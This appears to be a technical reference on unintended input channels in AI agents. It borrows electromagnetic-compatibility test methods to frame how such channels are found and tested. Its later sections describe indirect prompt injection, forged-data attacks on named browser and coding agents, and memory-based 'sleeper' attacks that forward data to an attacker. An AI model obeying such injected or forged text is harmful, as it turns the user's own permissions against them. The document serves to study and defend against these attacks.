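# Unintended input channels in deployed AI agents: how they cause failures and how to test for them

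## What counts as an unintended input channel

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. At each step, the model reads its context, which is a single sequence of text containing its instructions, the user's messages and everything retrieved so far. It then either calls a tool or gives a final answer. A tool is a program, such as an email search, whose output is added to the context before the next step. An input channel is any route by which information from outside the model can enter the context and change what the agent does. A channel is unintended if the agent's designers did not list it, or if they meant it to supply only facts but it also directs what the agent does.

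### One task through the loop

For example, a user might have an assistant that can search their email, read their calendar, open web pages, and read and write files on their laptop. The user asks it to find out when and where a workshop in Lisbon takes place, check that they are free on those days, and save a travel note in a folder named Trips. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar task, in which an agent finds mentions of an event in recent emails and saves a summary to a text file.

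Before the request arrives, the harness, the ordinary program that surrounds the model and runs its tools, has already written the developer's instructions, a description of each tool and a few details about the machine into the context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this step for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The Codex harness inserts the path of the current folder and the name of the user's command shell under the role "user", the same role as the person's own requests. Suppose the travel assistant receives today's date and a folder path in the same way.

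The model then issues a call to search email, and the harness runs it and appends a list of messages, newest first, with senders, subject lines and opening words. The model opens the organiser's email, which adds two dates, a link to the venue, and a request to confirm by Friday and book through a certain hotel. The calendar adds a dentist's appointment titled "DO NOT MOVE" and a reminder about an unpaid bill. The venue's page adds a street address, a cookie notice and a banner about rooms running out. Finally, the listing of the Trips folder includes a file named "travel_note_USE_THIS". The model writes the note, then produces a message for the user instead of another tool call, which ends the loop.

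The user wanted only two dates, an address and a yes or no, but everything else stays in the context too. Bolin explains that in Codex, each new prompt begins with the previous one unchanged, even when the user makes a follow-up request, until the harness replaces a long history with a shorter one. If the travel assistant works the same way, the hotel banner is still in the context when the user next asks for help answering a colleague.

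### One sequence of tokens

The harness keeps the sources apart by storing each item as a separate message with a role attached. But the model cannot take a list of messages as input, so the server combines them into one prompt and converts it into tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word.

From there the origin of a passage is hard to recover. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the embedding, the function that turns each token into a list of numbers for the model to compute with. The word "reply" gets the same numbers whether the developer wrote it or a stranger did, and no tag travels alongside to record the author. They then ask how well any test could tell trusted text from untrusted text by looking at the numbers. If the two are equally common, the lowest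 possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of numbers to 1 when the distributions never overlap. The error falls to zero only at TV = 1. For single tokens some overlap is certain, because instructions and data share a vocabulary. Deeper in the model, where the numbers for each token also reflect its neighbours, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not prove it, so the result is weaker there. It also leaves out designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that hand the decision about tool use to a program outside the model.

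Engineers solved a related problem in databases, SQL injection, by letting developers pass a user's input as a parameter, which the database engine never runs as a command. A language model has no equivalent way to separate data from instructions, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C explains this difference in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025.

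Developers train models to give some roles more weight than others, which helps but produces only a tendency, not a guarantee. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) explains that if the only evidence about whether a passage is a command lies in the passage itself, whoever writes the passage controls that evidence. Role labels don't solve the problem either. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models identify who is speaking from how the text sounds, even when that conflicts with the role label.

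The missing boundary causes errors even when nobody is attacking and the stray text contains no request. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) built 300 editing tasks. Each message opens with a request, continues with a pasted text and ends with a casual remark from the user on the next line, such as a complaint about a bad night's sleep. The user knows where the pasted text ends, but the model receives the whole message as one block. They ran each task with and without the remark and counted the cases in which the remark's meaning appeared in the edited text.

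All 20 models made this mistake, at rates from 7.7% (Llama-3.1-8B) to 66.7% (OLMo-2-32B). The rate was 19.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0% for GPT-5.6-sol. Putting a blank line before the remark did not significantly lower any model's rate. Explicit markers around the pasted text lowered the rate for 19 of the 20 models, to 2.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 11.7% for GPT-5.6-sol, and a further instruction to leave out anything outside the markers brought both to zero. The mistake was more common when the remark resembled the pasted material, such as a code comment typed under code. Claude Opus 4.8 made it in 56.0% of those cases. The tests were single-message editing tasks that used 24 stock remarks, so the percentages are not estimates of how often an agent with a mailbox would make the mistake. However, an agent encounters far more of these boundaries between pieces of text than a chat message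 contains, and it acts on what it reads.

### Three kinds of unintended channel

**Unlisted channels.** The travel assistant's designers would probably list email, calendar, web pages and files as its inputs. They might forget file names, which enter the context whenever the assistant lists a folder and are chosen by whoever named the file. A colleague who named a document "USE_THIS" meant the name for other colleagues. The bill reminder similarly entered the context as part of a calendar result. Christodorescu and colleagues include calendar events and desktop notifications, along with emails and web pages, among the places where an attacker can plant instructions. The folder path in Codex is a borderline case. Codex's engineers deliberately put it in the prompt as a setting, but it is also free text, because people can name a folder anything.

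A channel that the designers listed can still be an unintended input channel if it carries instructions they didn't plan for. For example, the designers may have an assistant read email to find an event's dates and venue, but the organiser's message may also ask the reader to confirm and to book a particular hotel. This sender is honest and is addressing the user. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker deliberately writes a similar request for the agent to find. Both requests reach the agent by the same route, and listing the channel only as "email" doesn't record that it can carry either one.

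**Ambient data** is information that is present in the agent's surroundings but that nobody supplied for the task. It can change the agent's behaviour even though it contains no instructions. Today's date is one example. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, with posts up to February 2026, is titled "OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations". List order is another example. Bolin reports an early bug in which Codex did not list its tools in a consistent order, so prompts differed unintentionally. This mattered because a changed prompt cannot reuse earlier computation, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

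These kinds overlap. "Unlisted" describes a route and "ambient" describes the information it carries, so a folder name can be both. The distinction is still useful because a different precaution misses each kind. A filter that looks for commands will miss ambient information such as a date, and even a careful review of email handling won't cover an unlisted route such as file names.

### When influence is a failure

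Influence is the change in the probability of an agent's actions when the content of one channel changes. It is not a fault in itself. If the venue's page gave a different address, an assistant that still wrote the same travel note would be malfunctioning. Pant and colleagues point out that a security rule against any influence from untrusted input would rule out ordinary question answering. Christodorescu and colleagues add that an agent can ignore every command in a document and still be biased by it, for instance by copying a misleading example from a tool's description into its own tool calls.

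The size of an influence also does not show whether an input channel is unintended. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes a test from StakeBench, a benchmark for web agents that shop. Researchers altered one product's image but left the text, ratings and page structure alone. The rate at which the agent selected that product rose from 10% to 76.67%, without any written instruction to choose it. A buyer may want pictures to count for a lot when choosing curtains, but presumably not when choosing printer cartridges. Someone must decide what a product image may change before anyone can call the result a failure.

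So each channel needs a statement of what it may and may not change. For the travel task it might look like this:

| What reaches the context | May change | May not change |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser's email | What the note says about the workshop; which venue page the assistant opens | Who receives mail; what the assistant books |
| Calendar entries | Whether the note reports the days as free | Which other files the assistant opens |
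| Venue's web page | The address in the note | Anything outside the note |
| File names in Trips | The new note's file name, so that it overwrites nothing | What the note says |
| Today's date | Which workshop counts as the next one | Anything else |

If the assistant's note mentions the Friday deadline, the organiser's email has had a permitted influence. If the assistant sends the confirmation itself, the influence is unpermitted, even if the reply is polite and the organiser is honest. Users who want such replies can allow the assistant to send them, but the organiser cannot. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, likewise argues that an authorised user, administrator or developer sets the policy and that outside content cannot widen it.

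Developers have published such rules for instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) ranks instructions by source, from the company's own rules through system, developer and user messages down to default guidelines. Tool results and quoted text rank lowest, with "No Authority", and the model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to them. This ranking handles the hotel booking well but helps less with ambient data, because a date or a list order contains no instruction to rank.

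The assistant has to act on some of what it finds in data, so a flat ban on doing so would be simpler but would stop it from doing its job. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives two examples: following a link on a web page and learning to use a programming interface from its documentation. The travel assistant has to follow the organiser's link to get the address. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that sets out to summarise one issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, finds that the issue depends on a second one, and summarises both. They distinguish this welcome adjustment from an injection by the provenance of the text that prompted the change (where it came from) and the scope of the change. Both belong in a channel statement, though Christodorescu and colleagues note that an agent's provenance information is hard to assess.

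Pant and colleagues offer a more formal rule. Two untrusted inputs with the same meaning should lead to the same decisions about refusals, tool permissions and writes to memory, however they are encoded. This rule catches disguised text, but read literally, it permits an agent to obey a plainly worded order from a stranger, because the order's meaning is allowed to affect decisions. It therefore cannot replace a statement of what each channel may do. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what influenced a decision and what supports it, which fits the travel case better. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. The banner about scarce rooms might hurry the assistant into a booking, but it is not evidence that the user wanted one.

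Writing the statement is the hard part because much of it depends on the task, which the designers do not know in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent asked to comment on one GitLab issue should have access only to that issue and its comment box, and that the next request may call for different permissions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that checking whether a written policy captures what people intended is an open problem. A table like the one above is a matter of judgement, and two competent designers could fill it in differently.

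### Source, path and victim

Electrical engineers have worked for decades on inputs that nobody designed. Electromagnetic compatibility (EMC) is the ability of equipment to work in its electromagnetic surroundings without disturbing other equipment. EMC engineers describe each problem in terms of a source that emits energy, a victim that malfunctions, and a coupling path, which is the physical route between them. A mains cable is meant to carry power, for example, but it also picks up radio signals. EMC engineers therefore look for every path by which energy could get in, including those not in the manual, and test the equipment against each one. In the travel example, the source is the hotel's marketing copy, the path is the tool that appends the whole page to the context, and the victim is the assistant. EMC requires only that equipment work acceptably amid disturbance, much as an agent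 has to keep within its permissions while reading all kinds of content. The comparison is this reference's own, and no published work appears to have put an agent through EMC-style qualification. It is meant as a guide to finding and testing channels, not as a claim that the physics is the same.

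## How electromagnetic compatibility engineers list and test coupling paths

Electromagnetic energy can travel from a source to the equipment it disturbs in only four basic ways, and it can enter that equipment at only a few kinds of place. EMC engineers use these two facts to decide which tests a product needs. At each place, they apply a disturbance of known strength and check whether the equipment keeps working.

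### Four coupling mechanisms

In conductive coupling, a disturbance travels through a wire or other metal that the source and the victim share. When a refrigerator's motor starts and the kitchen lights dim briefly, the disturbance has travelled along the house wiring.

In capacitive coupling, a changing voltage on one conductor creates a changing electric field, which moves charge in a nearby conductor without the two touching. For example, if someone touches the bare tip of a guitar lead plugged into an amplifier, the loudspeaker hums because the mains wiring in the walls has coupled to the person's body, and from there into the lead.

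Inductive coupling works through the magnetic field around a changing current. This field drives a voltage around any loop of wire it passes through. A charging pad powers a phone in this way, and an electric guitar hums near a large transformer for the same reason. If the field is uniform and passes straight through the loop, the size of the voltage is

V = 2πfBA

where f is the frequency, B is the magnetic flux density (the strength of the field) and A is the area of the loop. The US Department of Defense's *Requirements for the Control of Electromagnetic Interference Characteristics of Subsystems and Equipment* (2026), a standard better known as MIL-STD-461H, includes a worked example. A current of 0.14 ampere at 20 kHz spreads across 10 cm of a metal case and produces a flux density of 1.77 millionths of a tesla. If that field passes through a circuit loop of 20 cm by 0.5 cm inside the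 case, it induces 222 millionths of a volt. Most circuits would not respond to so little, but some of the low-frequency receivers on submarines work with signals of a millionth of a volt.

Radiated coupling happens further from the source, where electric and magnetic fields travel together as a radio wave. Any cable in the wave's path can act as an antenna. This is why a mobile phone can cause buzzing in a loudspeaker on the other side of a desk.

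The list of coupling mechanisms is short because energy can reach a circuit only through a conductor or a field, and electromagnetism has only two fields. The electric field usually dominates close to a high voltage, and the magnetic field close to a large current. Beyond roughly a sixth of a wavelength from the source, the two travel together as a wave. That distance is nearly 1,000 km for 50 Hz mains hum and about 5 cm for a 1 GHz phone signal. Conduction, electric fields, magnetic fields and waves are therefore the only four mechanisms, but an engineer who has considered all of them may still have overlooked a particular cable.

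A single disturbance can spread through several mechanisms in turn. For example, some power filters protect equipment by draining unwanted current into the metal structure around it. The Department of Defense tells Navy suppliers to use as few of these filters as possible. On a ship, the current flows through the hull to other equipment, where its magnetic field can disturb sensitive radio and sonar receivers.

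### Ports and the tests that match them

The main civil EMC standards, the IEC 61000 series from the International Electrotechnical Commission, describe equipment in terms of its ports, the places where electromagnetic energy can enter or leave. The enclosure counts as a port because fields can pass through its walls and gaps. The other ports are the power leads, the signal cables, the ground connection and, if the equipment has a radio, the antenna connection. An engineer can list the ports without knowing the circuits inside, by looking at the case and following every wire that leaves it. A desktop printer, for example, has an enclosure, a mains lead with a ground wire, and a USB cable.

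MIL-STD-461H, dated 17 April 2026, uses slightly different categories: power leads, cables, metal structure and antenna ports. It contains 19 requirements. The first letter of each requirement's code is C for conducted or R for radiated. The second is E for emissions, the energy that equipment gives off, or S for susceptibility, its tendency to malfunction under a disturbance. Thirteen of the 19 concern susceptibility. The Department of Defense sets out how all 19 apply to nine kinds of installation, including surface ships, submarines, each service's aircraft, and spacecraft. Each test applies to a given kind of installation in full, with restrictions, or only if the buyer specifies it. Equipment for several installations has to meet the strictest of their requirements.

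This table arranges five of the susceptibility tests by civil port:

| Port | Test | What the tester applies | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power leads | CS101 | Ripple on the supply voltage | All nine kinds of installation |
| Signal and power cables | CS114 | Radio-frequency current | All nine |
| Enclosure | RS103 | Radio waves from an antenna | All nine |
| Enclosure | CS118 | Sparks like those from a person carrying static charge | Aircraft and ground equipment that people operate; elsewhere the buyer decides |
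| Ground and structure | CS109 | Current through the metal case | Very sensitive equipment on ships and submarines; elsewhere the buyer decides |

Three further tests, CS103 to CS105, cover the antenna ports of radio receivers.

CS101 is designed around the port it tests, the power input. It checks whether equipment can tolerate ripple, a small unwanted alternating voltage on top of the normal supply. The tester connects a transformer in series with the power lead, raises the ripple to the required voltage at the equipment's input, and sweeps its frequency from 30 Hz to 150 kHz, or from twice the supply frequency to 150 kHz if the equipment runs on alternating current. The Department of Defense set the required voltage at about twice what power-quality standards typically allow, to leave room for differences between manufactured units.

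This makes sense only for a lead that connects to the ship's or aircraft's main power supply. Customers and laboratories have often disagreed about which leads those are. A test engineer's review in the trade magazine Interference Technology describes customers who ask for CS101 on a 5-volt USB input. Laboratories often gave in, then ran into trouble when they inserted test networks into a connection that could not support them. *MIL-STD-461H*, a review in In Compliance Magazine by a member of the group that drafts the standard, describes a similar dispute over a satellite. Its solar arrays supplied 28 to 32 volts, and one group of equipment converted this to its own 12-volt supply. The satellite's integrators insisted on testing the 12-volt leads as main power leads. They applied the ripple limit for supplies of 28 volts and below, so the 12-volt supply swung between 9.2 and 14.8 volts.

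The new version of the standard defines main power leads as those that connect directly to the platform's power source, and it exempts all others from CS101. The USB cable still has to pass CS114, which covers every interconnecting cable. All of these leads carry power, but whether CS101 applies depends on where the lead comes from. The equivalent for an agent would be to classify a calendar entry by who could have written it as well as by the tool that delivers it.

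### CS114, step by step

EMC limits are in decibels, because the currents involved range from millionths of an ampere to whole amperes. A decibel figure expresses a ratio on a logarithmic scale. The unit dBµA compares a current with one microampere (µA), which is a millionth of an ampere:

level in dBµA = 20 × log₁₀(current in µA)

One microampere is 0 dBµA. Every 20 dB increase multiplies the current by ten, and every 6 dB increase roughly doubles it. The strictest CS114 limit has a maximum of 109 dBµA, which is 10^(109/20) ≈ 282,000 µA, or about 0.28 ampere.

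CS114's full name is bulk cable injection. It simulates the currents that radio transmitters induce in the cables of a ship, aircraft or vehicle. A laboratory could try to do this with an antenna, but its cables are usually too short to pick up the lower frequencies as well as installed cables do. The Department of Defense reports that radio transmissions between 2 and 30 MHz have caused numerous problems on real platforms, yet equipment rarely shows problems at those frequencies in the antenna test, RS103. In CS114 the tester puts the current directly onto the cable:

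1. The tester calibrates the injection probe, a clamp that works as a transformer. They place it around the centre wire of a test fixture and raise the signal at 10 kHz until the current in the wire reaches the limit. They record how much power the probe needed, then do the same at frequencies up to 200 MHz.
2. With the probe still in the fixture, they run through the frequencies again as if testing a real cable, and check that the current stays within 3 dB of the limit.
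3. They move the probe to the equipment and clamp it around one cable bundle, which means all the wires that go to a single connector. A second probe, 5 cm from the connector, measures the current. The injection probe sits 5 cm from the second probe.
4. They apply the recorded power and sweep from 10 kHz to 200 MHz, switching the signal on and off 1,000 times a second.
5. They monitor the equipment throughout the sweep. If it misbehaves, they find the level at which the fault begins.
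6. They repeat the sweep for every other bundle. Power cables get an additional sweep with the return and ground wires outside the clamp.

The switching in step 4 matters because many circuits are unaffected by a steady radio signal but respond when its strength changes. A tester who forgets to turn on the switching could pass equipment that would fail in use, so the procedure includes a check that the switching is present.

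The sweep also has to be slow and move in small steps. Cables and filters resonate, so equipment may fail only in a narrow band of frequencies. The largest permitted step is 5% of the frequency below 1 MHz, 1% from 1 MHz to 30 MHz, and 0.5% above that. The tester waits at each step for three seconds, or longer if the equipment needs more time to respond. Each sweep has about 800 steps and takes at least 40 minutes.

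In step 4 the tester controls the power rather than the current, because the current depends on the cable. A shielded cable, for example, may carry much more current than the fixture did at the same power. To avoid overtesting such cables, the Department of Defense caps the current at 6 dB above the limit's highest value. For the strictest limit, the cap is 115 dBµA, or about 0.56 ampere.

The limits come mainly from measurements on aircraft. In the worst cases, each volt per metre of radio field produced 1.5 milliamperes in a cable, so 0.28 ampere corresponds to a field of almost 190 volts per metre. The strictest limit rises from 69 dBµA at 10 kHz to 109 dBµA (0.28 ampere) at 1 MHz, because cables pick up more energy as the frequency approaches their resonance. It stays there until 30 MHz, then falls to 101 dBµA by 200 MHz.

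This limit applies to equipment on the outside of an aircraft and to equipment on which the aircraft's safety depends. The limits for more sheltered places have a similar shape but lower values. The maximum is 89 dBµA (0.028 ampere) for spacecraft. Inside a submarine, it is 77 dBµA (0.007 ampere) up to 30 MHz, and the limit is higher above that frequency to allow for crew members' portable transmitters.

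The Department of Defense adjusts these limits when measurements show that a place is noisier than expected. Data from nine aircraft carriers included fields of up to 42 volts per metre in the hangar decks. Equipment there must now withstand 97 dBµA (0.071 ampere) between 2 and 30 MHz. Applying the ratio from the aircraft measurements to the 42 volts per metre field gives 0.063 ampere, slightly less than the current the equipment must withstand.

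Some laboratories have tried to save time by clamping the probe around several bundles at once. The bundles then share the current, and a vulnerable one may receive less than the limit. *In Compliance Magazine* calls this practice a chronic abuse of CS114. The drafters responded by adding the word "single" to the procedure's instruction to clamp the probes around a cable bundle.

### Finding the level at which equipment fails

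If the equipment misbehaves, the tester looks for its threshold of susceptibility, the level at which the fault sets in. Clause 4.3.10.4.3 of MIL-STD-461H gives the procedure:

1. Lower the signal until the equipment recovers.
2. Lower it by another 6 dB.
3. Raise it gradually until the fault returns. This level is the threshold.
4. Record the threshold, the range of frequencies at which the fault occurs, and the frequency at which the equipment is most susceptible.

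Above 1 GHz there is also a search for the worst frequency, but CS114 stops well below that.

Suppose a cockpit display goes blank during a sweep at 109 dBµA. The tester lowers the signal, and the picture returns at 100 dBµA (0.10 ampere). The tester continues down to 94 dBµA (0.05 ampere), then raises the signal slowly until the display goes blank again at 103 dBµA (0.14 ampere). The threshold is 103 dBµA. The display fails the test because it can withstand only half the required current.

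The Department of Defense notes that some testers used to stop at step 1 and record the level at which the picture returned. This is quicker, but it often gives a different answer because of hysteresis, meaning that the equipment's state depends on what has already happened to it. A signal too weak to start a fault may still be strong enough to keep it going. In the example, the quicker method would give 100 dBµA and make the display look more susceptible to interference than it is. Lowering the signal by a further 6 dB lets the equipment recover fully before the tester raises the level again.

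A threshold is more informative than a pass or a fail. With it, the display's designers know that they need to halve the current that reaches the circuit. A threshold is also useful when no contract sets a limit. The US Army and Air Force carry commercial medical devices on evacuation aircraft without requiring the manufacturers to meet MIL-STD-461H. Testers apply the usual signals, measure the threshold of any response, and give the results to the staff who decide whether the device may fly. However, a threshold describes only the signal that the tester applied, and equipment that works at the limit may fail at some weaker levels.

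### Making results comparable

Two laboratories that test the same radio should get similar thresholds. Much of MIL-STD-461H consists of rules for achieving this, and several of them would make sense for any system that reacts to its surroundings.

The equipment tested must have the same hardware and software as the units that the manufacturer will deliver, although testers may add code for diagnosing faults. The Department of Defense explains that suppliers sometimes submit early versions, which makes it hard to tell whether the differences from the delivered units affect the result. After any later change to the hardware or software, someone has to show that the equipment still complies, either by analysis or by repeating some of the tests.

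During susceptibility tests, equipment must run in its most susceptible mode. For example, a radio receiver should be listening for the weakest signal it is meant to detect. If the equipment has several modes, testers must cover enough of them to exercise all of its circuits, and explain their choice in the test plan. Testing a radio at three frequencies in each of three bands, once sending and once receiving, would take 18 runs of CS101. The Department of Defense suggests that six would be enough, because the result depends mostly on the radio's power supply and not on the frequency it is tuned to.

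Background electromagnetic noise must be at least 6 dB below the limit, which for a current or a voltage means no more than half the limit. Testers usually work in a shielded room, and they measure the background with the equipment under test switched off and everything else switched on. According to *In Compliance Magazine*, the new version of the standard requires laboratories to record an acceptable background level, which the previous version did not.

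Monitoring must not change the test result. Testers can usually rely on the equipment's own displays, sounds, outputs and self-tests. They may add monitoring circuits, but the wiring can become a new route for energy in or out.

The physical layout is fixed too. Cables must match those in the real installation. On the test bench, their first two metres run parallel to the front edge, 5 cm above the metal surface and 2 cm apart, so that they do not shield one another. Laboratories must now include photographs of the setup with dimensions. According to Interference Technology, this should make tests more repeatable but also increase the paperwork.

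MIL-STD-461H now explicitly treats any result above the limit as a failure, even if the excess is within measurement error. Interference Technology describes customers who argue that equipment 2 dB over an emissions limit should pass because the measurement is accurate only to within 3 dB.

The Department of Defense requires testers to inject current into redundant cables simultaneously, which is an exception to the rule about testing one cable bundle at a time. An aircraft may have two data cables for the same safety-critical function, so that one can take over if the other fails. If the tester disturbs only one, the other can carry the data and the equipment will appear immune, but a real radio wave would reach both. Similarly, an agent that checks an address in an email against a web page can be misled if the same person wrote both.

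### Grades of failure

To pass either CS101 or CS114, equipment must not malfunction, perform worse or give a wrong indication beyond the tolerances in its own specification. Both tests therefore depend on someone having decided in advance what performance is acceptable.

Civil tests in the IEC 61000 series also depend on a specification, but they grade failures by how the equipment recovers. Engineers commonly label the grades A to D. The table shows how they might apply to a shop's till, and to the travel assistant that was asked only to save a note about a workshop:

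| Grade | Outcome | Till | Travel assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Normal operation throughout | Records every sale correctly | Writes the correct note |
| B | A fault that clears without help | The screen goes blank for a second | Starts comparing hotels, then returns to the note |
| C | A fault that an operator has to correct | Freezes until the cashier restarts it | Stops until the user tells it to continue |
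| D | Permanent damage or loss of data | Loses the day's sales records | Overwrites the only copy of an older note |

The IEC's committees wrote these grades for electrical equipment, so the last column is only an illustration.

The grade that equipment needs depends on the disturbance. Civil standards typically require grade A under a continuous radio signal, because the signal may be present all day. They usually accept grade B after a static spark, which lasts only an instant, and grade C after an interruption to the power supply. A till whose screen goes blank for a second could therefore pass the spark test but fail the radio test.

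## How outside text comes to direct an agent's actions

Text from outsiders can redirect an agent when the model follows it as an instruction or trusts it as data. Most of this text arrives in the results of tools the agent calls during a task. It can also come from the agent's memory, tool descriptions, and product information that the agent reads without a specific request.

### An injected instruction, step by step

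Suppose the user asks the travel assistant to check recent emails for changes to the workshop programme. An indirect prompt injection could then proceed as follows:

1. An attacker sends the user an email that mentions the workshop. Part of the message addresses any AI assistant that reads it and tells the assistant to forward some of the user's mail. The attacker needs no access to the user's computer or conversation.
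2. The model calls the email search. The results include the attacker's message, because it contains the word "workshop".
3. The harness appends all the results to the context.
4. The context now holds two requests, the user's and the attacker's. If the model treats the attacker's text as an instruction, its plan changes.
5. The model issues a call to forward the mail. The harness runs it, because the call has the correct format and the assistant has permission to send email.

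The assistant can then go back to the programme and give the user a correct answer. It used the user's own permissions on the attacker's behalf, so the attacker never had to break into the mail account. Security engineers call this situation a confused deputy.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the attack in 2023 in *Not what you've signed up for*. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) note in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* that this early work covered attacks that take effect within a single turn.

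In a longer task, the attacker gets more than one chance because the model rereads the whole context before every action. If each reading had an independent 10% chance of success, four readings would give 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Real readings are not independent, but the timing of an injection does seem to matter. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of timing on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates email, chat, banking and travel planning. In tasks with four rounds of tool use, attacks succeeded 60.53% of the time when the injected text first appeared in round one, 15.38% in round two, 5.88% in round three and 0% in round four. Repeated reading is probably only part of the explanation, because the four groups may contain different tasks and an agent that first reads the text in the last round has little left to do.

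### Forged data

An attacker can also redirect an agent without giving it any instruction, by forging data that the agent has good reason to trust, such as the name of an email's sender. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this agent data injection.

An email tool usually returns each message as a record with separate fields. The mail service fills in the sender field, so the agent can normally rely on it, but whoever wrote the message controls the body. Punctuation marks show where each field and each record ends. An ordinary program reads these marks by exact rules, but a language model only estimates where the boundaries are. An attacker can therefore write a message body that resembles the end of one record and the start of another, with a colleague's name in the second record's sender field. The model then responds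 to one email from a stranger as if it were two emails, one of them from the colleague.

For example, the user might tell the travel assistant to book whichever hotel the organiser recommends. A forged record could then supply a recommendation that appears to come from the organiser. The assistant would be following the user's instruction, but it would be wrong about who recommended the hotel.

Choi and colleagues express the difference between the two attacks formally. Let I be the instructions, T the trusted data, U the data that outsiders can write, and A the attacker's text. In both attacks, A arrives as part of U. In a successful instruction injection, the model responds almost as if A were part of the instructions:

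response to (I, T, U + A) ≈ response to (I + A, T, U)

In a successful data injection, it responds almost as if A were part of the trusted data:

response to (I, T, U + A) ≈ response to (I, T + A, U)

They demonstrated three versions of the attack on agents that people already use:

| What the attacker forges | Agents affected | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The label that a web agent uses to identify a button | Claude in Chrome, Antigravity, Nanobrowser | The agent tries to show more reviews and clicks "Buy Now" |
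| The author of a comment on a software project | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | The agent runs a stranger's command as if a maintainer had suggested it |
| The record of an earlier tool call | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | The agent approves harmful code because a review seems to have taken place |

Asking the user for approval did not solve the problem. Claude in Chrome asked for confirmation before it clicked, but its message did not identify the button. The coding agents gave reasons that repeated the forged information.

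The button attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. The three vulnerable agents numbered the items on a page in order, so an attacker could predict a button's label. Atlas generates random labels while it runs. In separate tests of random labels on six models, no attack succeeded without the right label, but 60% to 100% succeeded when the attacker guessed it correctly.

The same six models, all from the second half of 2025, seem to identify boundaries in text more by its overall shape than by its exact punctuation. Without any defence, they returned forged values in 31.3% to 43.3% of tests on JSON, a common format for tool results, and in 33.3% to 100% of tests on web pages. The JSON attacks worked about as well with punctuation that an ordinary program would reject. Forging a complete record was much more effective than adding stray forged fields, which succeeded in only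 11.8% to 20.0% of tests.

Defences against injected instructions provided little protection. Choi and colleagues ran 108 data injections and 935 instruction injections in AgentDojo against an agent based on GPT-5.2. The instruction attacks almost never worked, with success rates between 0.0% and 0.7% for every defence and 0.2% with none. The data attacks gave very different results:

| Defence | How it works | Data injections that succeeded |
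|---|---|---|
| None | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Looks for injected instructions in incoming text | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Checks whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| CaMeL, without policies | Gives outside text to a second model that cannot call tools | 25.0% |
| Progent | Applies rules about which tool calls are allowed | 22.2% |

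Prompt Guard flagged 326 of the instruction attacks and none of the data attacks, which contained no instructions. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the 108 data attacks because the agent's actions fit the user's request. A fixed plan doesn't help much either when the plan is sound but one of its values is false. Only a strict version of CaMeL that tracks the origin of every value stopped all the attacks, and it reduced ordinary task completion from 86.5% to 36.5%.

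A tester who sends only commands through a channel could therefore conclude that it is safe even though forged data would get through. EMC laboratories avoid a similar mistake by testing a main power lead with both supply ripple and injected radio-frequency current.

### Text that acts in a later session

Clearing the context does not help if the agent has already saved the attacker's text elsewhere. Maloyan and Namiot use the term "sleeper channel" for a route by which outside content enters, stays in storage and takes effect later without further action by the attacker. They studied OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, which run continuously under their owner's identity and combine messaging, memory, scheduling and access to the computer.

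Their main example begins with an email that recommends a daily health check for the computer and includes a web address belonging to the attacker. OpenClaw summarises the email in a memory note that keeps the address. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from the email. The agent retrieves the note and creates a scheduled job that reports to the attacker's address. The scheduler then runs the job by itself.

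The owner did ask for the health check, so the agent is not disobeying anyone. But nothing connects the address to the stranger who supplied it. OpenClaw treats the new job as the owner's request, and the owner sees the tool's name but can't easily trace the address back to the email.

Besides a memory note, such text can be stored as a file, a scheduled job, or a skill, which is a set of instructions the agent saves for reuse. It may take effect when the owner makes a related request, when the agent consults it during its own routine, or when an outside event such as a timer triggers it.

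Maloyan and Namiot's paper mainly sets out a position and a proposed defence, and its experiments are small. They gave one unnamed model the memory note, the owner's request and OpenClaw's standard warning about outside content. In 19 of 20 trials, the model produced a valid scheduled job with the attacker's address. A two-stage version succeeded in 7 of 10 trials. These results suggest that a warning in the context is not enough, but they don't show how often the full sequence would work in practice.

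*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested a complete attack sequence on a simulated email assistant. For the attack to work, the agent had to store text from a malicious email, retrieve it when the user later discussed a sensitive subject such as tax, and then email the user's details to the attacker. A program wrote the attacks and improved them over up to 40 rounds, which made them harder to resist than a fixed set of known injections.

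After 100 harmless sessions, the attack still succeeded 80% to 100% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15% to 85% of the time with GPT-5-mini, depending on the type of memory. Without memory, the rates were 5% and zero, respectively, which is strong evidence that the attack worked through memory.

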